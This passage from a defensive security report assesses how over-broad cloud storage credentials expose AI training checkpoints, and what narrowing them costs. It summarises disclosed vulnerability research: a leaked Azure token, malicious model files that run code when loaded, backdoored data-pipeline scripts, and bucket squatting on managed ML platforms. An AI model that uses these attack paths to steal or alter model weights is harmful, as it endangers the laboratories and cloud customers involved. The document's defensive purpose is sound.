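| Downloads on researchers' computers | The researcher, and anyone who breaks into the computer | Block downloads from outside the cluster |

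## Evidence on over-broad storage credentials

Most evidence on over-broad storage credentials comes from security researchers who found one and reported what it could reach. Their cases include a leaked Azure token and credentials on several managed machine-learning platforms, which run customers' training jobs and models on the provider's machines. Surveys of cloud permissions provide some statistics, but they cover cloud software in general, not training jobs.

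### Microsoft's leaked SAS token

A GitHub repository offered image-recognition models from Microsoft's AI research division through an Azure download link. The cloud security company Wiz examined the link in June 2023. Its article, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, reports that the link contained an account SAS for the whole storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

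Microsoft (2023) describes the exposed data more narrowly, as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues. It says the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. The two accounts are compatible if the passwords in the backups no longer worked, but neither company discusses whether they did.

The token also gave full control of the files, although downloading a model requires only read access. The models were in a format based on Python's pickle, so an attacker could have replaced one with a file that ran code on the computer of anyone who used it.

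The repository had contained a token since July 2020 that was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after that date, someone changed the expiry to October 2051. The timeline doesn't include a reason, but an obvious one is that the public link had stopped working. Microsoft's scans had also found the link, but the company had wrongly dismissed it as a false positive. Microsoft revoked the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

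The table shows how other settings would have changed the outcome, assuming that the models had a container to themselves.

| Token | Private backups | Published models | Download link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account, full control (the actual token) | Exposed | Open to tampering | Works |
| Whole account, read-only | Exposed | Safe | Works |
| Models' container, full control | Safe | Open to tampering | Works |
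| Models' container, read-only | Safe | Safe | Works |
| Whole account, full control, one-hour expiry | Exposed for an hour | Open to tampering for an hour | Fails after an hour |

A read-only token for the models' container would have prevented both the leak and the risk of tampering, but the researchers would have needed a service SAS, or a user delegation SAS that they replaced every week. Microsoft recommends a lifetime of an hour or less for every SAS, which works for a training job that can renew its token but is too short for a link in public instructions.

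Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for files shared with outsiders, so that a carelessly issued token exposes only files meant for them. The example laboratory would need this precaution on Azure. If `lab-releases` and `lab-checkpoints` were containers in the same storage account, someone who shared r101 through an account SAS with read access would expose all 200 runs.

Neither company reports that an attacker used the token. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because Azure logs SAS use in detail only if an administrator has turned on that logging, and neither company says whether it was on for this account.

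### Default roles on AWS

A laboratory can also have a broad credential that nobody there chose. AWS creates or recommends a role when a customer first sets up some of its services. *Shadow Roles*, by researchers at the cloud security company Aqua Security, found that several of these roles could reach every S3 bucket in the customer's account.

| Service or project | Default role's access to S3 | Response |
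|---|---|---|
| SageMaker AI, for training and running models | List, read and write in every bucket, if the customer chose the quick set-up | AWS limited the role to buckets created during set-up |
| Glue, for preparing data | Full access to every bucket | AWS restricted the permissions it grants when creating the role |
| EMR Studio, for analysing large datasets | Full access to every bucket | AWS limited the role to the bucket chosen during set-up |
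| Ray, an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over many machines | Full access to every bucket | Ray's security team had not replied when Aqua Security published |

To show what an attacker could do with the SageMaker role, the researchers prepared a model that included their own code, which SageMaker ran when it loaded the model. The setting `trust_remote_code=False` appears to block such code, but it had no effect because it controls different software. The code then searched the account for Glue's buckets and added a backdoor to the scripts in them. The backdoor was designed to steal the credentials of the next Glue job.

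A narrower role would have kept the model's code out of Glue's buckets, though the code would still have run. Similarly, if an evaluation job loads an untrusted checkpoint with a credential for that checkpoint alone, the checkpoint's code can still run, but it can't use the credential to reach other storage.

The researchers also describe a route from Glue to control of the whole account. Administrators often keep templates for cloud resources in S3, and a Glue job that can write to every bucket could add a new administrator role to a template before someone deploys it. Write access to storage can therefore lead to permissions unrelated to storage. The job's own role would need write access only to its own prefix, and limiting it to that prefix would block this route.

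AWS's changes apply to newly created roles. AWS told affected customers by email to narrow their existing roles themselves, so accounts set up before the change may still contain the broad ones. A laboratory that uses Ray on AWS should look for a role called `ray-autoscaler-v1`. The researchers found its broad access written into Ray's source code.

AWS can also broaden an existing policy by mistake. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) reports that in December 2021 AWS added `s3:GetObject` to a managed policy for its support service, although it had intended the service to see only metadata. A laboratory that attaches an AWS-managed policy should check it when first using it and monitor it for later changes.

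### Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's managed platform for training and running models. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two flaws in the platform. The team demonstrated both in its own test project, and Google has since fixed them.

One flaw involved custom jobs, which run a customer's own training code. These jobs ran under a service agent, an identity that Google manages for the platform. The agent could create, read, write and delete every Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project, and using it required only permission to create a custom job. In the example laboratory, a researcher whose account could read only r101 could have submitted a job and read all 200 runs. Narrowing people's accounts doesn't protect checkpoints if the platform runs their code under a broader identity.

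The other flaw let one deployed model copy all the others. The researchers altered a model so that it ran their code when Vertex AI deployed it. That code ran under an account with read-only access to the files of every model deployed in the project, including other teams' models. Although Google's console didn't let users export tuned language models, the account could copy their adapters, the extra weights that tuning had produced, directly from the storage buckets.

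If Google had given each deployed model an identity limited to its own files, the researchers could have copied only the model they had supplied. Making the account read-only prevented them from altering or deleting anything, but it did not prevent theft.

The bucket access in the first flaw covered one project, so keeping r001 in a separate project would probably have protected it, as long as nobody had granted the agent access there. Unit 42 recommends keeping test environments separate from production and letting very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones.

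Agent Engine, a newer part of the platform, runs AI agents, which are programs that let a model act through software tools. It had a similar default. For Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers deployed an agent that fetched its service agent's credential from the machine's metadata service. With this credential, they could list and read every bucket in the customer's project.

Google changed the deployment process and documented which identities Vertex AI uses. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the AI agent needs. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions, so a laboratory should assume it has to restrict them itself. It can test the result by trying to list and read other runs from inside a deployed agent or job, instead of relying on the permissions of the person who started it.

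A later flaw in Vertex AI had a different cause. Unit 42 found that some versions of Google's SDK, the library for calling the platform, uploaded models to a bucket with a predictable name if the user hadn't chosen a bucket. An attacker could create that bucket first, receive the victim's model and replace it with a malicious one.

A token with a Credential Access Boundary probably would have prevented this, since it works only on the buckets named in its rules. The upload would have failed with a permission error, and an engineer could have noticed the wrong bucket name. Choosing the bucket explicitly also avoids the problem. Limiting the victim's roles on its own buckets might not have prevented it, because the attacker controlled who could write to the other bucket.

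### SAP AI Core

SAP, a business software company, runs customers' training jobs on its AI Core service. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers with an ordinary customer account used one training job to take over the service's Kubernetes cluster. Most of the five flaws they reported concerned isolation between customers rather than the scope of a storage credential.

After getting around its network restrictions, the job could reach internal services that required no authentication. These included six shared file systems containing customers' code and training data, arranged by customer ID. Another service let the researchers start a pod with full control of the cluster, from which they could have read other customers' models. Narrower S3 credentials would not have protected these files, because the researchers didn't need a storage credential to reach them.

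Credential scope mattered more for data outside the service. Customers store access keys in AI Core so that their jobs can fetch data from other clouds, and control of the cluster gave the researchers access to those keys in plain text. They retrieved the keys they had stored for their own cloud accounts, including AWS. An attacker who took a customer's key to a single training dataset could have copied only that dataset, while a key to every bucket would also have exposed the customer's checkpoints.

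The researchers also found AWS keys in the configuration of a logging service. They report that the keys gave access to the service's own bucket of logs, which SAP says weren't sensitive, and mention no access to other buckets. If the keys worked only on that bucket, this is a small example of a narrow credential limiting the damage from a leak.

SAP fixed one flaw and replaced the affected secrets in February 2024. Twelve days later, the researchers bypassed the fix using two new flaws. By 15 May 2024, SAP had fixed everything they reported. Wiz says the research compromised no customer data.

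### Surveys of granted and needed permissions

These cases show what broad access can expose, but not how common it is. Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured this in 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, which runs short programs called functions on demand. Their tool finds the AWS calls in a function's code, works out which permissions those calls need, and compares them with the developer's policy. In 376 applications, or 47.7 per cent, the policy granted more than the tool identified as necessary.

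In one task manager application, five functions shared six permissions on a database. Each function needed only one permission, but the function that listed tasks could also delete them. The laboratory's shared role is over-broad in the same way.

The 47.7 per cent figure counts unnecessary actions, so it says little about how many objects a program can reach. By that measure, the only excess in r101's training job under the shared role would be deletion, although the job could read 198 runs that it has no use for. The study's counts of resource rules are more relevant to checkpoints:

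| Feature of the application's policies | Applications | Share of 789 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rule that applies to every resource | 354 | 45% |
| At least one rule that uses a prefix pattern | 253 | 32% |
| One shared policy for all functions, and no separate ones | 699 | 89% |
| Separate policies for each function, and no shared one | 52 | 7% |

AWS doesn't let administrators limit some actions to particular resources, so not all of the 354 rules are mistakes. The sample also comes from public code that uses one deployment tool, and companies may edit such policies before using them. The study's averages are less reliable than its counts, because its introduction gives an average of about 419 permissions granted per application and its evaluation gives 683. For AI laboratories, the study is best treated as evidence that developers often share policies and use wildcards, not as an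 estimate of how many training jobs have too much access.

Most other figures come from companies that sell tools for managing permissions and therefore benefit from alarming results. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) uses data from its own cloud security product, so it probably describes Tenable's customers. Tenable collected most of the data between April and October 2025, but continued until December for AI services. Orca Security, Datadog and Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) provide further measurements.

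| Source | Finding | What it says about checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Tenable | 18% of organisations had an over-privileged role that AWS's AI services could assume | These services often handle models, but the figure doesn't show how many buckets a role could reach |
| Tenable | 73% of SageMaker roles were inactive | Roles often remain after the work has ended, and may keep their access |
| Orca Security | In 12% of organisations, one permissive role was attached to more than 50 machines | This is the closest match to a shared training role |
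| Datadog, 2024 | More than 18% of AWS virtual machines and 33% of Google Cloud ones had sensitive permissions | A job that obtains its machine's credential may bypass its own narrow one |
| Oso | 2.4 million workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days | It measures people's access, not that of jobs |

Tenable doesn't give a sample size or say how many organisations used AWS's AI services. If many didn't use them, the share with over-privileged roles would be higher than 18 per cent among those that did.

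Surveys of permission use can overstate or understate how much unnecessary access a credential grants. A permission unused for 90 days may still be necessary. For example, a training job may need to read its own checkpoints only after a crash. On the other hand, a job that reads a single checkpoint counts as having used `s3:GetObject`, even if its credential could read every other run. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, an earlier study, found that identities used only 1 per cent of the permissions granted to them. Neither that figure nor the 4 per cent for workers measures how much of a bucket a laboratory could safely close to a job.

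Vendor figures can also change meaning as others repeat them. SC Media's *Lax cloud resource monitoring exposes sensitive data* covers a study of 25 large enterprises and reports that 92 per cent of identities with sensitive permissions had been inactive for more than 90 days. Sonrai Security, the company behind the study, says on its website that excessive permissions cause 92 per cent of the "permissions attack surface". Both give an average of 11,290 identities per enterprise, so they appear to describe the same data. Both accounts indicate that unused access was widespread, but the 92 per cent figure can't support a more precise claim.

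Outside companies may have broad access too. Datadog found that 10 per cent of third-party integrations had permissions that let the vendor read all the data in an AWS account or take over the account. Tenable reports that 14 per cent of organisations exposed more than three-quarters of their cloud resources to trusted third parties. If a laboratory narrows the credentials of its training jobs but gives a monitoring or backup company access to every bucket, that company's credentials can still be used to read every checkpoint.

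### What developers disclose

Developers rarely say publicly how much storage a job's credential can reach. OpenAI's 2024 account of its research infrastructure, for example, describes time-limited access grants and approval by more than one person for storage that holds model weights. These measures control who gets access and for how long, but a laboratory could apply both and still give an approved training job access to every run in the bucket.

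Published guidance tends to focus on larger measures. RAND's 2024 report introduced Security Level 5, which could plausibly stop the most capable state attackers. Early work on meeting it has focused on steps that take years, such as building secure facilities and buying suitable hardware. Narrowing credentials doesn't require years of preparation. A laboratory can start by listing every identity that can read its checkpoint bucket, including those its cloud provider created, and testing which training runs each one can open.

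## The cost of narrow credentials against one shared credential

Replacing the shared credential helps the example laboratory a lot by some measures and a little by others. It also creates more work, and a policy mistake will eventually stop a training run.

### How far each credential reaches

Suppose an attacker steals the training credential of one run, picked at random. Under the shared role, that credential can read all 200 runs. If each run has its own credential, r001's can read one run, the 150 fine-tuning credentials can read two each, and the 49 independent ones can read one each:

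**(1 × 1 + 150 × 2 + 49 × 1) ÷ 200 = 1.75 runs on average**

By this count, narrowing cuts the loss from one theft by a factor of about 114. But the count overstates how well narrowing protects r001, the base model, whose weights are the laboratory's most valuable. Its own credential and the 150 fine-tuning credentials can all read its final checkpoint, so the theft of one random credential still exposes it in 151 cases out of 200. An attacker who steals random credentials from two different runs gets r001 about 94 per cent of the time.

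| Measure | Shared credential | One credential per run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that a stolen training credential can read, on average | 200 | 1.75 |
| Runs that it can overwrite | 200 | 1 |
| Runs whose training credential can read r001 | 200 | 151 |
| Runs whose training credential can overwrite r001 | 200 | 1 |

Narrowing therefore protects r001 very well against tampering and poorly against theft.

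The laboratory can lower the 151 by limiting when jobs can read r001. A job that fine-tunes the whole model loads r001 once, at the start. After its first save it can resume from its own checkpoint, so the broker can leave r001 out of later credentials. If each fine-tuning run lasts ten days, the runs start at evenly spread times, and only each run's first one-hour credential includes r001, then on average fewer than one of the 150 runs can read r001 at any moment. A job that crashes before its first save would need r001 again. A job that trains only an adapter would need it at every restart, because its checkpoints don't contain the base weights.

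Another option is a separate loading service that copies r001 to the machines before a training job starts, so the job doesn't have to read it from storage. Only that service and r001's own jobs would need a credential for r001. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for evaluation, built for speed. One loading job on each machine puts the model in shared memory, the evaluation jobs read it from there, and a coordinator clears the files afterwards.

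Neither change protects the fully fine-tuned models, which may be nearly as useful to a thief as r001. An adapter is of little use without its base model, so the best protection for r001 combines adapters with a loading service. Even then, an attacker who runs code inside a fine-tuning job can copy the base weights from memory without a storage credential.

### Load on AWS's token service

A large job can request many credentials at once. *L4* (2025), a study of training failures, cites Llama 3 405B, which trained on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. AWS sets a default quota of 600 STS requests per second for each account in each Region. The table applies that quota to a job of this size with eight GPUs in each machine.

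| Who calls AssumeRole | Calls at each start | Time needed at 600 a second | Average rate with hourly renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every GPU's process | 16,384 | 27 seconds | 4.6 a second |
| One process per machine | 2,048 | 3.4 seconds | 0.6 a second |
| The broker, once for the whole job | 1 | Under a second | 1 an hour |

Hourly renewal uses less than 1 per cent of the quota if the processes renew at different times. But processes that start together also renew together, and repeat the burst every hour unless each adds a random delay.

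The times in the table hold only if nothing else in the account is calling STS. AssumeRole shares the quota with five other operations, including GetCallerIdentity, which programs use to check their identity. If every process also calls GetCallerIdentity, the start takes about 55 seconds. When a caller assumes a role in another account, the call counts only against the quota of the caller's account, so a broker in its own AWS account doesn't compete for quota with the laboratory's other software.

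If all 16,384 GPUs sit idle for 27 seconds, the laboratory loses about 124 GPU-hours, which is tolerable. It is a bigger problem if a program stops retrying. In a Red Hat ticket, installations failed across many jobs on AWS because the installer hit a rate limit on IAM, the service that manages roles, and stopped after three attempts. Software that creates a role for every run could fail in the same way. AWS's *How do I resolve API throttling or "Rate exceeded" errors* recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each refusal. It also states that customers can't raise these rate quotas, but according to AWS's quota page, they can open a support ticket to raise the one for STS. A laboratory that needs a higher rate should confirm with AWS that it can get one before designing a system that depends on it.

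Calls that AWS's own services make to STS don't count against the customer's quota. This exemption covers EKS Pod Identity and probably S3 Access Grants, since AWS describes Access Grants as making the AssumeRole call itself. Both services have other limits, but AWS publishes few numbers for them. AWS says the operation behind Pod Identity can return a throttling error, but *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service endpoints and quotas* lists no rate for it. For Access Grants, the limits AWS lists are on the number of instances, locations and grants, not on calls.

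Pod Identity reduces the load because an agent requests credentials once for each machine instead of once for each pod. With the older EKS method, IAM roles for service accounts, every pod exchanges a signed token at STS by calling AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity. That operation isn't among the six that share the 600 requests, but AWS warns that STS may throttle pods that call it too often. STS also has to fetch the keys that verify those tokens from the cluster's identity provider, which may have its own limit, so AWS advises letting STS cache them. With either method, the laboratory should start as many idle pods as the real job will use, before running it, and check whether any fail to get a credential.

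### What a halted run costs

Permission errors are rare in published failure records. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* lists 7 among 2,575 job failures in 2023. They accounted for 0.01 per cent of the GPU time used by failed jobs, and the typical one appeared within a minute of the job starting. Ten failures to reach S3 storage accounted for 2.12 per cent, partly because those jobs had run for almost 39 hours on average.

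These counts aren't enough to predict how often narrow credentials would stop a job, because a permission error may involve a local file and the counts don't include how broad the jobs' storage access was. They do show why the timing of a failure matters, since a wrong prefix that stops a job in its first minute wastes almost no GPU time, while a credential that fails at a renewal two days later stops thousands of busy GPUs.

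Restarts expose missing read permissions. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained its 175-billion-parameter OPT model on 992 GPUs. At about three restarts a day, a large job that can't list its own checkpoints will soon fail to resume, but a small fine-tuning job with the same fault may run for weeks before its first crash reveals it.

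The following estimate is for a job that crashes because S3 rejects a save. It assumes that an engineer notices at once, takes 30 minutes to find and correct the policy, and needs another 10 minutes to restart the job and load the checkpoint. The large job saves every nine minutes, roughly the MLCommons rate, and the small job saves every hour.

| | Training on 16,384 GPUs | Fine-tuning on 64 GPUs |
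|---|---|---|
| Work lost since the last good save | 9 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Finding and correcting the policy | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Restarting and loading | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 49 minutes | 100 minutes |
| GPU-hours lost | About 13,400 | About 107 |

A 49-minute halt is 0.06 per cent of the large job's 54-day run, and 16 such halts would lose 1 per cent. If the fault occurs at night and nobody notices for four hours, the loss rises to about 79,000 GPU-hours. A reliable alert therefore saves more GPU-hours than a faster search through the policies.

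Better checkpointing software can avoid most of the loss. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* found that the machines' ordinary memory could hold several checkpoints. A separate thread then wrote them to remote storage while training continued. If S3 rejects a write, the job can keep training and retry while someone corrects the policy, and it loses work only if it crashes in the meantime.

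### The work for people

When a request is refused under the shared role, an engineer has one role's policy to check. With narrow credentials, the engineer may also have to check a session policy, a bucket policy, a key policy and the run's record in the broker, and S3's error message names only one type of policy. Some failures don't look like permission problems. For example, AWS's list of Pod Identity errors includes a time-out when a pod contacts the agent on its own machine. In a private cluster, the cause may be a missing network route to the service that issues the credentials.

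Part of this diagnosis can be automated. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* describes a tool that matched logs against known errors and passed those it didn't recognise to a language model. The tool reduced manual intervention by around 90 per cent, although the paper describes this as not a rigorous assessment. A similar tool could recognise S3's refusal messages and alert the policy maintainers instead of the training team.

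New comparisons cause more frequent delays. A researcher who wants to test r101 against r102 needs access to both, and if r102 belongs to another team, someone has to approve her request. Under the shared role, she can run the test without asking. An approval may take only a minute, but she may wait a day to get it, and some comparisons will never happen because asking is a nuisance.

Reviews take time too. The 200 runs need about 1,200 grants if each kind of job has its own identity. At a minute per grant, a full review takes 20 hours, and a tired reviewer is likely to approve whatever is there. It is better to generate ordinary grants from the register and have people review only the exceptions.

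Exceptions are the most serious long-term problem with narrow credentials because a few can undo much of the benefit. Suppose ten of the 200 training credentials get permission to read every run, each for a reason that was sensible at the time. The average reach of a stolen credential then rises from 1.75 runs to about 11.7. Every exception should have an owner and an end date, and the software should remove it on that date without waiting for a review.

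None of these sources measures how much time a laboratory spends narrowing credentials. Smolen, whose company narrowed access in a file-transfer service and a data pipeline, argues that the method saves effort because developers can enforce the separation in one place instead of checking every line that builds a file path. That experience applies to checkpoint code with regular prefixes, but it applies less to research, where access patterns change from week to week.

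### The case for keeping the shared credential

The shared credential lets researchers work quickly, and it has fewer parts that can fail because a job that uses it doesn't depend on a broker, a register of runs or a correctly written template.

Changing permissions can also cause an outage in software that seems unrelated. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes a case at Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company he runs. Engineers were moving some database queries from a shared system account to individual users' accounts so that they could grant access more precisely. In doing so, they made users' existing access to some underlying tables explicit. A query that built a configuration file then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file over a built-in limit and crashed software that routed customers' traffic. Most traffic recovered after about three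 hours.

The change in that incident only altered what a query returned, and older code relied on the previous result. No database refused a request. Checkpoint software can have the same weakness. If a training script lists `runs/` to find its latest checkpoint and treats any error as "no checkpoint yet", a new restriction on listing will make it restart from step zero without an obvious failure.

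Cloudflare's outage is a single case, and a check on the file's size before distribution would have contained it. It still supports the view that a laboratory should not change an important run's permissions while the run is in progress.

Other controls also limit theft, and they may protect r001 more than narrow credentials do. A network egress control restricts what data can leave the cluster and where it can go. If outside connections from the cluster can carry only 10 megabits a second in total, copying the 140 GB of 16-bit weights takes 31 hours instead of two minutes, which leaves time to respond to an alarm. A bucket policy can also refuse requests from outside the laboratory's own network, so that a credential copied to an attacker's computer is useless there. These controls protect r001 whichever of the 200 runs the attacker breaks into, whereas narrow credentials protect it only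 if the attacker breaks into one of the 49 independent runs.

A laboratory that can adopt only one measure against the theft of its base model should probably choose the network controls. But the cluster must be able to reach S3, so code in a job could still upload weights to an attacker's S3 bucket unless an administrator also restricts which buckets the network route can reach. Network controls also don't prevent deletion or tampering inside the cluster, because neither sends data outside.

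The argument that narrow credentials slow research applies mainly to read access. Researchers often need to read other people's checkpoints but seldom need to overwrite them, so a laboratory can narrow write access without slowing its research much.

### Designs in between

The table compares several arrangements for the 200 runs. For the design with team credentials, it assumes ten teams with 20 runs each, all of which use r001.

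| Design | Runs one training credential can read | Runs it can overwrite | Identities | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared credential | 200 | 200 | 1 | A faulty script or a compromised job damages any run |
| Narrow writes, shared reads | 200 | 1 | 200 | S3 refuses a save because of a mistake in a run's name or record |
| One credential per team | 20 or 21 | 20 | 10 | Comparisons between teams fail, and access breaks when a run changes teams |
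| Narrow access to r001 only, with a loading service | 199 | 199 | 3 | New fine-tuning stops if the loading service fails |
| One credential per run | 1 or 2 | 1 | 200 | Comparisons and restarts fail when a job needs an unlisted checkpoint |
| One credential per run, with a loading service for r001 | 1 | 1 | 201 | The failures of both previous designs |

Restricting writes while sharing reads offers the best tradeoff between security and disruption. The policy allows `s3:GetObject` on every run but `s3:PutObject` only on the job's own prefix, so researchers can still compare any models. The 200 identities can share one AWS role if its policy takes the prefix from a session tag. This design prevents most accidents and tampering but leaves theft as easy as before, so it relies on network controls to keep the weights from being stolen.

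Team credentials need less administration than any other option except the shared credential. In an AWS example, one grant lets a directory group read everything under one project's prefix. A laboratory could organise its runs the same way, though long training jobs should use a role instead of a researcher's identity. Someone who steals a team credential can read about a tenth of the laboratory's runs, and also r001, because all ten teams need the base model.

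Protecting only r001 takes three identities: the shared role, r001's own role and the loading service. The design works if the 150 runs built from r001 store adapters. If they store full weights, the laboratory has to protect them too, which means narrow credentials for three-quarters of its runs.

### Moving a laboratory off the shared credential

A laboratory can narrow its credentials gradually, starting with changes that can't stop a job:

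1. Give every job a session name that includes its run, such as `r101@job-7`. Without this, the logs show only that someone used `training`.
2. Turn on CloudTrail's data events for `lab-checkpoints`, which record individual reads and writes of objects. Keep them long enough to include a crash, a return to an earlier checkpoint and the less frequent comparisons.
3. Write a policy for each kind of job from these records.
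4. Check the proposed policies against the logged requests, then try them on a small run.
5. Enforce the policies on new runs, with narrow writes before narrow reads.
6. Remove the shared role's access once no job uses it.

AWS offers a tool for step 3. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* explains that it examines up to 90 days of CloudTrail events for a role and produces a policy template with the actions that the role used. For checkpoints it has serious blind spots:

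- It doesn't identify actions from data events, so reading and writing objects don't appear, even if CloudTrail recorded them.
- It leaves placeholders where the names of resources belong, so an administrator must still work out the prefixes.
- It includes actions that AWS denied, so a job's failed attempt to do something forbidden can end up in the template as a permission.
- It can't use trails created by AWS Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts.

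The tool can still help with the other AWS services that the shared role uses. Google Cloud's IAM recommender similarly compares the permissions a principal has with those it has used, and it suggests smaller roles rather than a separate prefix for each run. On Azure, an administrator can start from the storage account's logs if logging has been turned on.

For the prefixes, the laboratory can query the data events directly. This query works in Athena, AWS's service for searching files in S3:

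```sql
SELECT split_part(useridentity.arn, '/', 3) AS session_name,
       eventname,
       regexp_extract(
         json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key'),
         '^runs/[^/]+/') AS prefix,
       count(*) AS requests
FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.bucketName') = 'lab-checkpoints'
  AND errorcode IS NULL
GROUP BY 1, 2, 3
```

For r101's jobs, the result should show reads under `runs/r001/` and reads and writes under `runs/r101/`. The last condition excludes failed requests. The log stores the prefix of a list request in a different field, so list requests need a second query. If the result also shows r101 reading `runs/r057/`, an engineer should ask why before adding it to the policy, because a log of past use may include mistakes or even an attack.

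Logs also omit operations a job hasn't performed yet, such as resuming after a crash, so the laboratory should compare each generated policy with the list of permissions that kind of job needs.

A broker allows a safer version of step 4. For a few weeks, it can generate and log a narrow policy for each job while still issuing the broad credential. A nightly script then compares each job's requests with its policy and reports those that S3 would have refused.

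The trial on a small run should include requests that ought to fail, as AWS does in its demonstration of session policies for Pod Identity. A trial job for r101 should save, list and load its own checkpoints, continue past its first renewal, and then fail to read or overwrite r102's.

The laboratory should switch all of a run's machines to narrow credentials at once. Cloudflare introduced its change gradually across a database cluster, and for a while good and bad configuration files alternated every few minutes. According to Prince, this helped convince engineers at first that they were under attack. A job in which half the machines can save and the other half can't would be just as confusing. Existing runs can keep the shared role until they finish, with a deadline for the longest ones, and an engineer should have the old policy ready to restore.

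### Emergency access

Even with careful preparation, a mistake will eventually block an important job. The laboratory therefore needs break-glass access, an emergency route to a broad credential that people normally can't use. Without it, engineers under pressure tend to create their own route, often by attaching a bucket-wide policy that nobody later removes.

The emergency route must not depend on systems that may have failed. During Cloudflare's outage, logins through its own access product failed for most users, although existing sessions kept working. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Global Outage Traced to Internal Database Change* (2025) reports that Cloudflare's staff were also locked out of an internal dashboard. Engineers used internal bypasses to reduce the impact more than an hour and a half after the first errors. A laboratory could be locked out in the same way if its emergency role works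 only through its broker, its cluster or its single sign-on.

On AWS, the laboratory could create a role called `checkpoint-emergency` that only one separate AWS user can assume. One person would hold that user's password and another its hardware security key, so neither could act alone. Because the user assumes the role directly, the one-hour limit on role chaining doesn't apply, and the session can last up to 12 hours, long enough to keep a job saving through most broker outages.

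Emergency access can still be narrow. Every night, a script could save the current session policy for each active run somewhere that doesn't depend on the broker. If the broker failed, the two people would pass r101's stored policy in the AssumeRole call and give the resulting credential to r101's job. They would use the role's full access only if the stored policy was the problem.

Each use of the emergency role should alert someone outside the on-call team, and staff should then correct the policy or record that made it necessary. Jobs must not be able to start this process themselves, because an attacker inside a job could then cause a failure to get broader access. The laboratory should also rehearse using the role with the broker switched off and a small run in progress, because if nobody has used the role for a year, someone may have removed its permissions during a clean-up.
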